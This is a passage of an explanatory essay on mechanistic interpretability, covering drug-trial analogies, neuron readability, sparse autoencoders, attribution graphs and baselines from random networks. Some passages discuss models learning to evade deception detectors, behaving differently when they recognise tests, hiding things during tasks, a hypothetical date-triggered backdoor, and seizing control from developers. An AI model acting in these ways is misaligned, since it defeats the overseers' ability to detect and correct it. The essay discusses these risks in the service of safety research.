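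Another problem is that the second scan measures the same thing as the first. The comparison assumes that the patient is getting better when the sign of the disease goes away. In the late 1980s, cardiologists discovered that this assumption can be badly wrong.

A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system and cause extra heartbeats. These can develop into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping blood. Doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to prevent sudden deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested this idea. The review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that the trial enrolled 1,498 heart attack survivors with at least six extra beats an hour. Of these, 755 received one of two drugs, encainide or flecainide, and 743 received a placebo.

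The investigators stopped the trial early, after an average of ten months. The drugs had suppressed the extra beats, but patients who took them were 2.5 times as likely to die as those on the placebo, and 3.6 times as likely to die of a disturbed heart rhythm. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for all deaths was 1.6 times, so chance can't easily explain the difference. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, a second trial of another drug of this type ended in 1992, again because more of the treated patients had died.

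A smaller trial of a related drug, lorcainide, shows how good such a treatment can look if you check only the internal sign. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that in the sixth week, 2 of the 24 available patients on the drug had severe rhythm disturbances, compared with 13 of the 34 available on the placebo. By then, 9 of the 48 patients who had started on the drug had died, compared with 1 of the 47 who had started on the placebo. The investigators called lorcainide an effective treatment for arrhythmia and noted that they had not designed the study to measure survival.

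Developers face the same problem if they retrain a model until a feature linked to deception stops activating. The model may have become honest or merely learned to evade the detector, or the retraining may have done some other harm. A second scan for the same feature would give the same reassuring result in each case, so developers would need to test the model's behavior, or something else inside it, to distinguish them.

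Eric Ho of Goodfire has also compared interpretability to the study of drugs. The podcast summary in Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* likens understanding how a model processes information to studying a drug's biochemistry as well as its clinical outcomes. CAST supports studying both, but it also suggests trusting the clinical outcomes when the two disagree. This helps least with the most serious AI risks, because researchers can't run a trial in which the outcome is a model taking control from its developers, as cardiologists could run one that counted deaths. They have to judge such risks from indirect signs, which CAST shows can be very misleading.

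Philosophers disagree about what CAST proves. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes two readings. Jeremy Howick uses the case to argue that doctors should trust statistical evidence over reasoning about mechanisms. Bennett Holman thinks it mainly illustrates the financial influence of drug companies, and so isn't a good enough reason to prefer one kind of evidence over the other. If Holman is right, the lesson for AI is more about who examines the models. Many of the people who study the internals of the most advanced models work for the companies that sell them.

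The trial's results also have limits. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticizes doctors for later avoiding the drug in patients with quite different heart conditions, whom CAST had not studied. Interpretability researchers can make the same mistake by assuming that an intervention that worked or failed in one model will do the same in another.

### Treatment without a mechanism

Medicine also provides some support for the view that partial understanding is enough. Surgeons began using ether widely after a public demonstration in Boston in 1846, when nobody knew how it worked. Scientists have since identified many of the molecules that anaesthetics act on, but they still don't fully understand how this makes people unconscious. Meanwhile, anaesthetics have spared a great many patients severe pain.

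The history of anaesthesia is a good argument against the view that developers must explain a model completely before they can make it safer. But anaesthetists could succeed without a theory because they could quickly see whether the drug was working. A patient who has had too little moves or cries out, and one who has had too much breathes badly. Even so, chloroform killed some healthy patients before doctors learned to use it more safely.

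Much of the credit therefore belongs to observing outcomes, and the equivalent in AI is black-box methods. Anyone who cites anaesthetics to defend partial interpretability has to explain why developers shouldn't just test models' behaviour more carefully.

Since the 1940s, anaesthetists have often given patients muscle relaxants along with the anaesthetic, which stop them from moving. Very occasionally, a patient is awake during an operation and can't show it. Anaesthetists therefore measure how much anaesthetic the patient is breathing out, and some also monitor the electrical activity of the brain. They can do this without a theory of consciousness. The readings are imperfect, but anaesthetists can compare them with what patients remember afterwards.

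Google DeepMind's team wants to use probes in much the same way, as a rough internal signal when behaviour may be misleading. The comparison works well for faults that eventually become apparent, because developers can then learn how reliable the signal is, but less well for deception that is never discovered.

### Where models are easier to study than bodies, and where they are harder

Kästner and Crook consider the objection that biology is a poor example to follow because scientists don't fully understand living things either, especially the brain. They reply that AI systems are much easier to study because developers have complete access to them. Amodei gives neuroscientists much the same reason to work on AI.

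The ability to make exact copies of a model may be the greatest advantage interpretability researchers have over medical researchers. The CAST heart-drug trial needed about 1,500 patients because people differ, and a doctor can't give the same person both the drug and the placebo over the same ten months. An interpretability researcher can run two copies of a model on the same input, change one activation in one of them, and attribute any difference to that change. They can repeat this on thousands of inputs in a day. If an experiment damages the model, they can reload the original weights.

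The microprocessor study shows that these advantages don't produce understanding by themselves. They do make wrong explanations easier to catch, because researchers can test each one with little time and effort, whereas cardiologists took years to learn that their drugs were killing people.

Models also have disadvantages as subjects. A doctor can rely on anatomy worked out centuries ago, whereas developers release new models every few months. Ameisen says all the neurons differ from one version to the next, although similar concepts recur and overlap in similar ways. For example, the concept of basketball is close to the concept of Michael Jordan in most models.

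Kästner and Crook expect many findings to carry over from one system to another. They cite a theoretical argument by Cao and Yamins that systems which perform complex tasks efficiently should work in similar ways. They also see an advantage in how slow the work is. If governments required some explanation of a system before anyone used it where mistakes could be disastrous, the delay would give the public time to influence the decision. A company racing its competitors would probably see that delay as a disadvantage.

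Progress in interpretability is harder to judge because nobody has the correct explanation of a large language model to compare results with. By contrast, pathologists can check a radiologist's diagnosis, and Jonas and Kording could consult the design of the chip they studied. They recommended that neuroscientists test their methods on systems people already understand. Interpretability researchers can do the same with small networks whose workings they know or models in which they have planted a fault. A method that fails these tests is unlikely to work on a real model, though one that passes may still miss a fault that nobody planted.

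A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a tumour looks the same whether or not the patient knows about the scan. Training can also favour models that evade a detector. The nearest medical parallel is antibiotic resistance, in which a drug kills susceptible bacteria and leaves resistant ones to multiply. Neither process requires intent. Doctors keep some antibiotics in reserve so that bacteria have less chance to become resistant to them, and developers have a similarly good reason to keep some detectors out of training.

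## Whether the parts of a language model can be read by people

Researchers who study language models have not agreed on a basic unit comparable to the cell in biology. After 2022 much of the field gave up on the obvious candidate, the neuron, but in 2026 several studies reopened the question of whether people can read neurons. If they can, researchers can study a model directly, without first training a second model to break it into readable parts.

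### Why researchers turned away from neurons

In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 write short explanations of the neurons in GPT-2. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%. The same year, Anthropic rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

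Polysemantic neurons can appear even when a model has enough neurons to give each concept its own, so superposition is not the only possible explanation for these results. Suppose a model has two neurons and only two concepts, which it stores as the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). These directions are at right angles, so neither concept interferes with reading the other and there is no superposition, but both neurons still respond to both concepts.

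SAEs were a remedy in either case, but they seem to have found only a small part of what a model contains. Of the 34 million features in the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, only about 12 million became active in the test sample. If Amodei is right that even a small model may contain a billion concepts, and if each active feature stood for a different concept, the SAE had found roughly 1% of them.

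The reconstructions also made models much worse at predicting text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that a model with one layer's activations replaced by an SAE's version predicts text only about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq thought few people outside the field realised this, because papers reported the damage as a rise in loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Reducing the loss gets harder as it falls, so a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes far more training than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. Tracing a circuit requires SAEs at several layers at once, which may do further damage. Leo Gao largely agreed with Bushnaq, while Nanda cautioned that the conversion into computing power is hard to do well.

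Some SAE features also miss cases they should cover. Training rewards an SAE for using few features at a time. The word "snake" always begins with S, so the SAE can use one fewer feature by building the direction for "begins with S" into its feature for "snake". The general feature then stays inactive on "snake", and a researcher who relied on it would miss the word. This problem is called absorption. The Stanford blog post *Methodological disaster zone* points out that SAEs have also done worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering models.

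### What a neuron in a current model computes

In many current language models, a neuron compares the residual stream x with two learned directions, g and u, and multiplies the results:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

The neuron then adds its activation times w to the stream, where w is a fixed direction specific to that neuron. SiLU works much like the ReLU, leaving large positive numbers almost unchanged and bringing large negative ones close to zero. The first factor, SiLU(g · x), therefore acts as a gate. If g · x is 3 and u · x is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If u · x is −2 instead, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts 5.7 times w from the stream. If g · x is −3 and u · x is 2, the gate is almost closed and the activation is only about −0.3.

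A neuron can have one function when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles.

The formula also suggests why neurons might be a natural unit. SiLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating a model's concepts, as in the example with two neurons, would change what the model computes. After the MLP adds up the output directions, concepts are no longer tied to particular axes. Arora and colleagues think this is why their circuits were so much smaller when they measured neurons rather than the MLP's output.

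Arora and colleagues used matched sentences, one about an athlete and one about athletes, to find that about 100 neurons control the verb. Researchers can't make such pairs for many behaviours they care about, so the team repeated the search without the partner sentences, comparing each neuron's activation with zero, and the findings held. But the experiment covers only one grammatical choice, and it measured how few neurons matter, not whether people can say what each neuron does.

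### The cat and the car again

While at OpenAI, Nick Cammarata helped produce some of the original evidence for superposition, which came from the image model InceptionV1. In his October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that he and his colleagues misread that evidence. According to *Media Monitor*, he now thinks the model's famous cat-and-car neuron was detecting a V shape shared by cat faces and the fronts of cars.

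This explanation is plausible, but almost any two pictures share some shape. A good way to check it would be the test Olah's team used for curve neurons. If the explanation is right, plain V shapes in different colours should activate the neuron, and pictures of cats and cars without the V should not.

The second famous example was a circuit that Cammarata and Olah found in 2019. A car feature in one layer appeared to spread across unrelated dog neurons in the next. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature there so that later neurons could read it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. This seriously weakens the example, since overlapping storage helps a network only if it can separate the concepts again, as the ReLU does in the triangle.

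Cammarata also retrained the network, whose last layer originally had almost no neurons that people could interpret. He kept the size and training data the same but added newer architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons are easy to interpret.

He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds. This doesn't fit the idea that networks combine unrelated concepts because they have too few neurons, since the smallest versions should then have combined them the most.

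This is strong evidence against superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1, but it is harder to apply to language models. The toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained had to reconstruct every concept they were given, so merging two concepts into a broader one would have counted as an error. An image classifier can ignore differences that don't affect its answer. A language model is somewhere in between, because it has to predict text about nearly everything and can't merge many concepts without predicting worse.

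### Neurons with offshoots

Cammarata attributes most of the apparent polysemanticity that remains to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect things related to its original pattern during training, and then things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who looked only at the finished neuron would think these patterns were unrelated, but the connection is obvious to anyone who has watched the neuron develop.

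In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, researchers estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and the researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. The model has about 1.6 million neurons with two poles each, so the remainder is about 65,000 to 130,000 poles.

The jump from 1.7% to 90% exaggerates the progress since 2023 because the newer standard is easier to meet. The 1.7% is the share of neurons whose activations a short explanation could largely predict, while the 90% is the share of poles whose various triggers seem to belong together.

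Cammarata acknowledges that much depends on definitions. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines of the period. Whether it has one function or several depends on how weak an activation must be before researchers ignore it. Their tools can also make a neuron's activations seem less related than they are. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's apparently unrelated activations turned out to predict that the next word would be "boat", which the tool had missed because it analyzed only the preceding text.

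The word "related" worries me more in cases like "iy", where the connection appears only after someone looks for it, than in the case of the *Titanic*.

It would help to run a blind test in which raters judge whether two jobs are related without knowing if they came from the same neuron or from different ones. If the raters also called most of the pairs from different neurons related, the 90% figure would be weak evidence that jobs from the same neuron are related.

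### Do the descriptions predict anything?

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper by Tigges and colleagues, studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

The researchers first tested whether weak activations matter. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. If most of a neuron's effect comes from its strongest activations, people can focus on those when describing it, and they are also the easiest to describe.

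They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones it affects, and grouped its activations into modes by these connections. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for "tornado". They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

Finally, the researchers tested the AI agents' descriptions of individual neurons in three ways:

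| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Use the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text | 95% accuracy |
| Switch the neuron off and replace its strong activations with ones predicted from the description | Recovers 73% of the damage that could be restored |
| Write new text that activates the neuron | Stronger activation than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text |

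The 95% result is the least impressive, because random text is an easy comparison. The description "western American states" would probably pass this test for the Colorado neuron, since random passages seldom mention any of those states. Passages about Utah would be a harder test. The second test is more demanding because the description has to predict how strongly the neuron fires on each token, and the prediction has to work inside the model. The third test shows that the descriptions apply to text the agents had never seen.

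Good descriptions still wouldn't show that neurons are special, because an AI agent can usually come up with a description of the texts that most activate any direction in a model's activations, even one chosen at random. Tigges and colleagues therefore include random directions as a baseline in their analysis of what neurons compute. How far neuron descriptions exceed that baseline in accuracy is better evidence that neurons are the right unit than their accuracy alone.

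In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) calls for the same tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. Developers most need explanations for unusual inputs like these, and a description that works on ordinary text may fail on them. testingthewaters also proposes that an explanation should tell people more about what the model will do than they could learn by reading the prompt.

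### How many neurons does one token need?

A 2.9% rise in loss sounds negligible, but it is less so by Bushnaq's yardstick. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, of which 1.7 comes from unpredictability in the text that no model could remove. (Both figures are invented.) A 2.9% rise increases the avoidable part from 0.3 to 0.358, or by 19%. On the scaling curve that Bushnaq used, the avoidable loss falls roughly in proportion to computing power raised to the power of −0.15, so the damaged model would match one trained with

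1 / 1.19^(1/0.15) ≈ 0.31

or about a third of the computing power. That is much better than Bushnaq's estimate for a single SAE, especially as the researchers removed activations at every layer. But the weak activations clearly do something.

Researchers posting as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, ran a similar test on 23 open models. They measured how many neurons each model has to keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still went up:

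| Model family | Weights | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The study also qualifies Goodfire's figure. The model Goodfire tested has one expert that processes every token, and the experiment left that expert unchanged. When inneratom-ai included it in the count, the share of active neurons kept rose from 7.8% to about 18%, or to 12% if all the neurons were ranked together.

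These numbers are consistent with the finding that about 200 neurons explain the model's choice of verb. Those 200 account only for the difference between the scores of two words, which is a much narrower task than preserving the model's predictions as a whole, as the hundreds of thousands have to do.

### One neuron and two Johns

Most earlier work interpreted a neuron by what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in a Llama model becomes active for two otherwise unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel, which is John's. In both cases, the neuron promotes the word "John". An automated description based on the neuron's inputs didn't mention the name.

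To interpret these outputs, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It measures how small changes at one layer affect what the model computes later, averages the result over many positions in text, and uses the average to translate activations into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that some positions contribute so much noise that they corrupt the average. Shone and Dunlap also tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

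A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes it easier to compare neurons in different parts of a model. Facts were more spread out, and it usually took changes to many neurons to make the model get one wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

The 1% figure is encouraging, but it measures something narrower than whether each neuron has one meaning. A neuron can only add or subtract its fixed direction w, so its output can vary less than the inputs that trigger it. Someone using the "John" neuron to detect discussion of the Bible would also get alerts for password cracking. Knowing what a neuron promotes helps explain the model's next word, but monitoring a model also requires knowing when the neuron fires.

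### Superposition between the neurons

Even if every neuron were perfectly readable, superposition could still exist elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the resulting errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. Compression is also much more necessary in the stream than in the neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 459,000 neurons write to a stream of 4,096 numbers, or 112 neurons for each number, so the neurons' output directions can't all be at right angles to one another.

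Nanda also still thinks superposition is real. Cammarata's work on InceptionV1 can't settle this part of the dispute, because that model has no residual stream.

Overlap in the stream makes the connections between neurons hard to read, even when the neurons themselves are clear (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*). Researchers can calculate how strongly one part influences another by multiplying the direction that the first part writes by the direction that the second part reads. In the triangle, a part that writes A has a connection of −0.5 to a part that reads B because the two directions overlap. If A and B never occur together, the connection has no effect, so training does not tend to remove it. But someone looking only at the weights might conclude that A suppresses B.

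Anthropic found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku between features that were never active together across millions of tokens. To study such connections, Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer model and scored each connection by how much it changes the output and whether the change improves the model's predictions. This can separate useful connections from accidental ones, but only for the text researchers run the model on. A connection that does nothing on ordinary text might matter on an unusual prompt that activates both features.

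Directions may also behave less simply than the arithmetic of the triangle suggests. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) constructed a single steering vector that produces four different behaviours at four different strengths. He also constructed two vectors that each produce one behaviour but, when added together, produce an unrelated third. He searched for these vectors deliberately, and a model may never use anything like them, though Hewitt replies that nobody has a good definition of a natural direction. His experiments don't show that neurons behave this way, but they are a reason to test the effect of a neuron's output at several strengths.

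### What a readable neuron is good for

Readable neurons would let researchers skip training an SAE and avoid the errors in its reconstructions. Researchers could also follow the same neuron through a model's training, which is harder with SAEs because SAEs need extra computation at each stage. Shone and Dunlap found that steering a model through its neurons works about as well as steering it with trained methods.

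It is much less clear how far readable neurons help with complicated behaviour. According to *Media Monitor*, Potts said that Cammarata's essay doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Researchers at Transluce, where Arora and Wu did their work on verbs, say that readable neurons did not explain complex behaviour. A catalogue of neurons also leaves out the model's attention modules.

The number of activations adds to the difficulty. At 286,000 neurons per token, an agent that wrote 10,000 tokens during a task would produce nearly three billion activations that matter to its predictions. Researchers would have to pick out the few relevant to their question. Arora and colleagues could do this for the verb because they knew the right answer and the wrong one. A developer who wants to know whether an agent is hiding something usually doesn't have two such answers to compare.

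## Whether explanations of a large model can be true and complete enough

A model that completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin". The answer alone doesn't show which explanation is true.

An explanation is faithful if changing the parts of the model it names changes the model's behaviour as the explanation predicts. If the model finds a state's capital by first identifying the state as Texas, replacing its internal representation of Texas with that of California should make it answer "Sacramento". If it has only memorised the answer, the replacement should make little difference.

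An explanation is complete if it leaves out nothing important. The model might do both things at once, in which case the story about Texas would be faithful but incomplete. Researchers can look for gaps as in the verb experiment. They can disable the parts an explanation names to see whether the behaviour survives, and keep only those parts to see whether it disappears.

Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, who apply the philosophy of science to interpretability, define faithfulness by how closely the intermediate steps of an explanation match the model's activations at each layer. Matching outputs isn't enough under their definition, since a calculator and a person can get the same answer to every sum by different methods.

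### From Dallas to Austin

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for testing such explanations, which Lindsey and colleagues used on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first trained a replacement model, in which 30 million features replace the MLP neurons and the attention modules stay the same. These features are trained to imitate what each MLP block computes from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs activations at one point in a model.

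The replacement model's calculations differ somewhat from the original's. For each prompt, the researchers compute the differences and add them back as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. The replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but this isn't evidence for the explanation, because the error nodes would make the outputs match however bad the features were.

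The researchers then draw an attribution graph, which shows how the active features, the tokens of the prompt and the error nodes influence one another and the answer. The strength of each link is

influence of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

and a feature's total input is the sum of the links leading into it. If a "Texas" feature had an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it would contribute 2 to that feature's input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the researchers remove the weak ones and group similar features by hand. The finished graph for the Dallas prompt contains both the step through Texas and the shortcut.

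Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model no longer named a capital. It answered "Sacramento" when they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found with a prompt about Oakland.

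This last result would be hard to explain if the model had no Texas step. The experiments are less informative about the details, because the researchers changed whole groups of features at once. Ameisen and colleagues also usually tried a change at several layers and kept the version with the largest effect. In a broader check, one feature's influence on another in the graphs predicted the effect of switching the first one off fairly well (correlation 0.72). But when the researchers made the same change in the replacement model and the original, the effects differed more with every layer.

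### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues succeeded on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including the Dallas prompt. Error nodes give a rough idea of how much is missing even from a successful graph. In one graph for a smaller model, Ameisen and colleagues could trace 61% of the influence on the answer back to the prompt. Removing nodes to make a graph readable loses more. On a more lenient score, a 236-node graph for a made-up acronym accounted for 87% of the important inputs, and a 27-node version accounted for 58%.

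Even these scores overstate how much of the model has been explained. They count a feature whether or not anyone has interpreted it correctly, and they are calculated with the model's attention patterns taken as given. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose option B, 1945, when asked whether the Second World War ended in 1776, 1945 or 1865. The graph traced this choice to a feature for text that follows "(B)", but didn't show how the model had picked out 1945.

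Another prompt used jumbled capitals and spelling to disguise a request for software that searches for passwords. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source. They weren't surprised, because the prompt was unlike ordinary text, as attackers' prompts often are.

### Explanations that fail on new inputs

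Earlier studies had already shown that an explanation can look right on one kind of text and fail on another. In 2021, researchers at Google studied a neuron in BERT, an early language model, by reading the sentences that activated it most. It seemed to respond to one concept in one dataset and to a different concept in another. Someone who saw only one of the datasets would have had no reason to doubt their interpretation.

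In 2023, a Google DeepMind team reported months of work on how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, answers multiple-choice questions. They found attention heads that pick out the letter of the correct answer, and developed a compact description of what these heads look for. The description worked well when the options had the usual letters, A to D, but explained only part of what the heads were doing when the options had random letters.

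Hendrycks and Hiscott cite both studies as reasons to doubt reverse engineering, but the studies more strongly support stating which inputs an explanation covers and testing it on other inputs before relying on it.

### Features in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain where the signal seemed to track the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested so many spots that some were bound to match by chance, and it didn't correct for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gathers similar false discoveries from research on AI.

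In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of open language models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the activations. Another model described the features, then tried to use the descriptions to recognise where the features were active. In many cases, it was about as accurate as it was for features from trained models.

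One feature in a randomised network responded to the word "small". This can happen because even random weights process the same word similarly each time. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word a new random representation, the scores fell almost to chance. The trained models had richer features, which responded to a wider range of words in later layers, but the scores didn't reflect this.

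Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and restricted the SAE. They fixed its directions at random values, fixed the patterns that activate its features, or let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start. The restricted SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones:

| Test | Restricted SAE | Fully trained SAE |
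|---|---|---|
| Variance in activations accounted for | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well descriptions fit the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept with few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

An SAE of this kind could still learn a good deal despite the limit on how far its directions can move. A direction could turn by up to about 37 degrees, enough to give it a cosine similarity of 0.6 with an initially unrelated concept. Two random directions in a model of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

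The group's other experiment is harder to explain away, because the researchers knew which directions the SAEs should find. They created artificial activations in a space of 100 dimensions by adding up about 20 directions at a time from a list of 3,200. Some directions were much rarer than others, as concepts are in real text. Three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7–9% of the directions, though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variance. The best type recovered 43%. The recovered directions were almost all among the most common, which suggests that SAEs may well miss a rare but dangerous one.

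*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on random versions of a network and calculating

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. In one experiment, probes on every layer of BERT told positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance. But they weren't significantly better on any layer than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. A random network still preserves information about which words are in a review, so a probe can learn to associate "awful" with negative reviews even if the model doesn't represent the reviewer's opinion.

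For large models, researchers can use comparisons that need less compute, such as shuffling the labels or randomising a single block. Heap and colleagues also want measures of how abstract a feature is. Korznikov and colleagues propose using their restricted SAEs as a standard baseline.

These results cast serious doubt on scores for descriptions and reconstructions, but much less on the Sacramento experiment, because a random network has no knowledge of state capitals to redirect. Interventions can also mislead, since researchers have found apparent causal explanations even in random networks when their method allowed enough flexibility in matching an explanation to the activations.

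### Several explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with six hidden neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in more than one way, such as by checking for "at least one, but not both" or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

The network was small enough for the researchers to test every possible circuit, and 85 of them reproduced its behaviour perfectly on their own. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates, for a total of 45,543. The researchers also took two candidate algorithms and searched the network for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under intervention. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

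In a network this small, 85 circuits must overlap heavily, so the totals overstate the disagreement. It is still a real problem that two different algorithms passed the same strict test. Larger networks had more explanations, while networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer. Language models are vastly larger and also learn vastly more tasks, so it is hard to predict whether they would have more explanations or fewer.

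*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes an even simpler case. A network copies its input, which is 0 or 1, to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either neuron is 1. Someone proposes that only A matters:

| Experiment | Prediction if only A matters | What the network does |
|---|---|---|
| Set B to 0 | Output equals input | Output equals input |
| Set A to 0 | Output is always 0 | Output equals input |
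| Set B to 1 | Output equals input | Output is always 1 |

The explanation passes the first experiment, which is the usual test of a circuit. The rival explanation that only B matters would pass the equivalent test, and the two are equally simple, so simplicity can't decide between them. Only the other experiments show that both neurons matter. In a large model, nobody knows in advance which experiments will separate the candidates. Until someone finds them, researchers should report every explanation that fits.

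Méloux and colleagues note that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if people only want to predict or control a model. Either explanation would predict this network's normal output. But if a developer removed A to stop a dangerous behaviour, the behaviour would continue.

### Twenty steps in a row

Most behaviours that worry developers probably involve more steps than naming a capital. Take an invented explanation with 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole explanation is right is

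0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

To be 95% sure of a whole 20-step chain, researchers would need to be about 99.7% sure of each step. Testing the steps separately would help a lot. If an experiment catches 80% of wrong steps and never rejects a right one, a chain whose steps all pass has about an 81% chance of being entirely right.

Researchers sometimes get steps in an explanation wrong. Ameisen and colleagues found a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They had earlier thought, based on examples of text, that it represented any sum ending in 5. They could correct the mistake because they had run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and could see when the feature was active. The same check isn't possible for refusals, because nobody can list every situation in which a model might refuse a request.

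Shorter chains of steps leave less room for error, and Anthropic designed its replacement model partly to produce them. Each feature can act directly on many later layers, which in one comparison reduced the average path from 3.7 steps to 2.3. But some of this reduction came from merging steps. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with separate features for each layer showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another, while the version with shorter paths did not show this. If the original model also works that way, the shorter explanation is easier to follow but less faithful.

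### How could anyone measure completeness?

Hilton estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, but this figure depends on what he is counting. The 200 or so neurons that control the verb in Llama 3.1 8B are about 0.04% of its neurons, so he must be using a stricter standard than whether neurons are readable. According to *Media Monitor*, he thinks Cammarata's essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His figure makes more sense as a judgement about how much remains to be understood than as a measurement.

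Gao measures an explanation by replacing activations with the ones it predicts, but an average over many inputs can hide the rare failures that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers are very unlikely to discover this behavior by sampling ordinary inputs, so he thinks methods that examine the model's internals are more promising.

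Hilton also proposes a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, the "matching sampling principle". Roughly, people who understand a model's structure should be able to estimate its average behaviour at least as accurately as they could by using the same computing power to run it on random inputs. This would be a demanding test of completeness, because omitting anything important from the explanation would make the estimate worse. So far, his team has tried methods for estimating rare events on language models with one to four layers.

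Mathematical proof is an even stricter standard. In 2024, a group led by Jason Gross trained small transformers to pick the largest of a few numbers, then tried to prove how often they were right. Someone who doesn't understand the model can do this by running it on every input, which takes about 17 million runs (64⁴) for four numbers from 1 to 64. Someone who knows how the model finds the largest number can cover whole groups of inputs at once, so their proof can be much shorter. But if their explanation leaves something out, the proof has to assume the worst about the missing part, which weakens the guarantee. A short proof with a strong guarantee is therefore good evidence that they understand the model.

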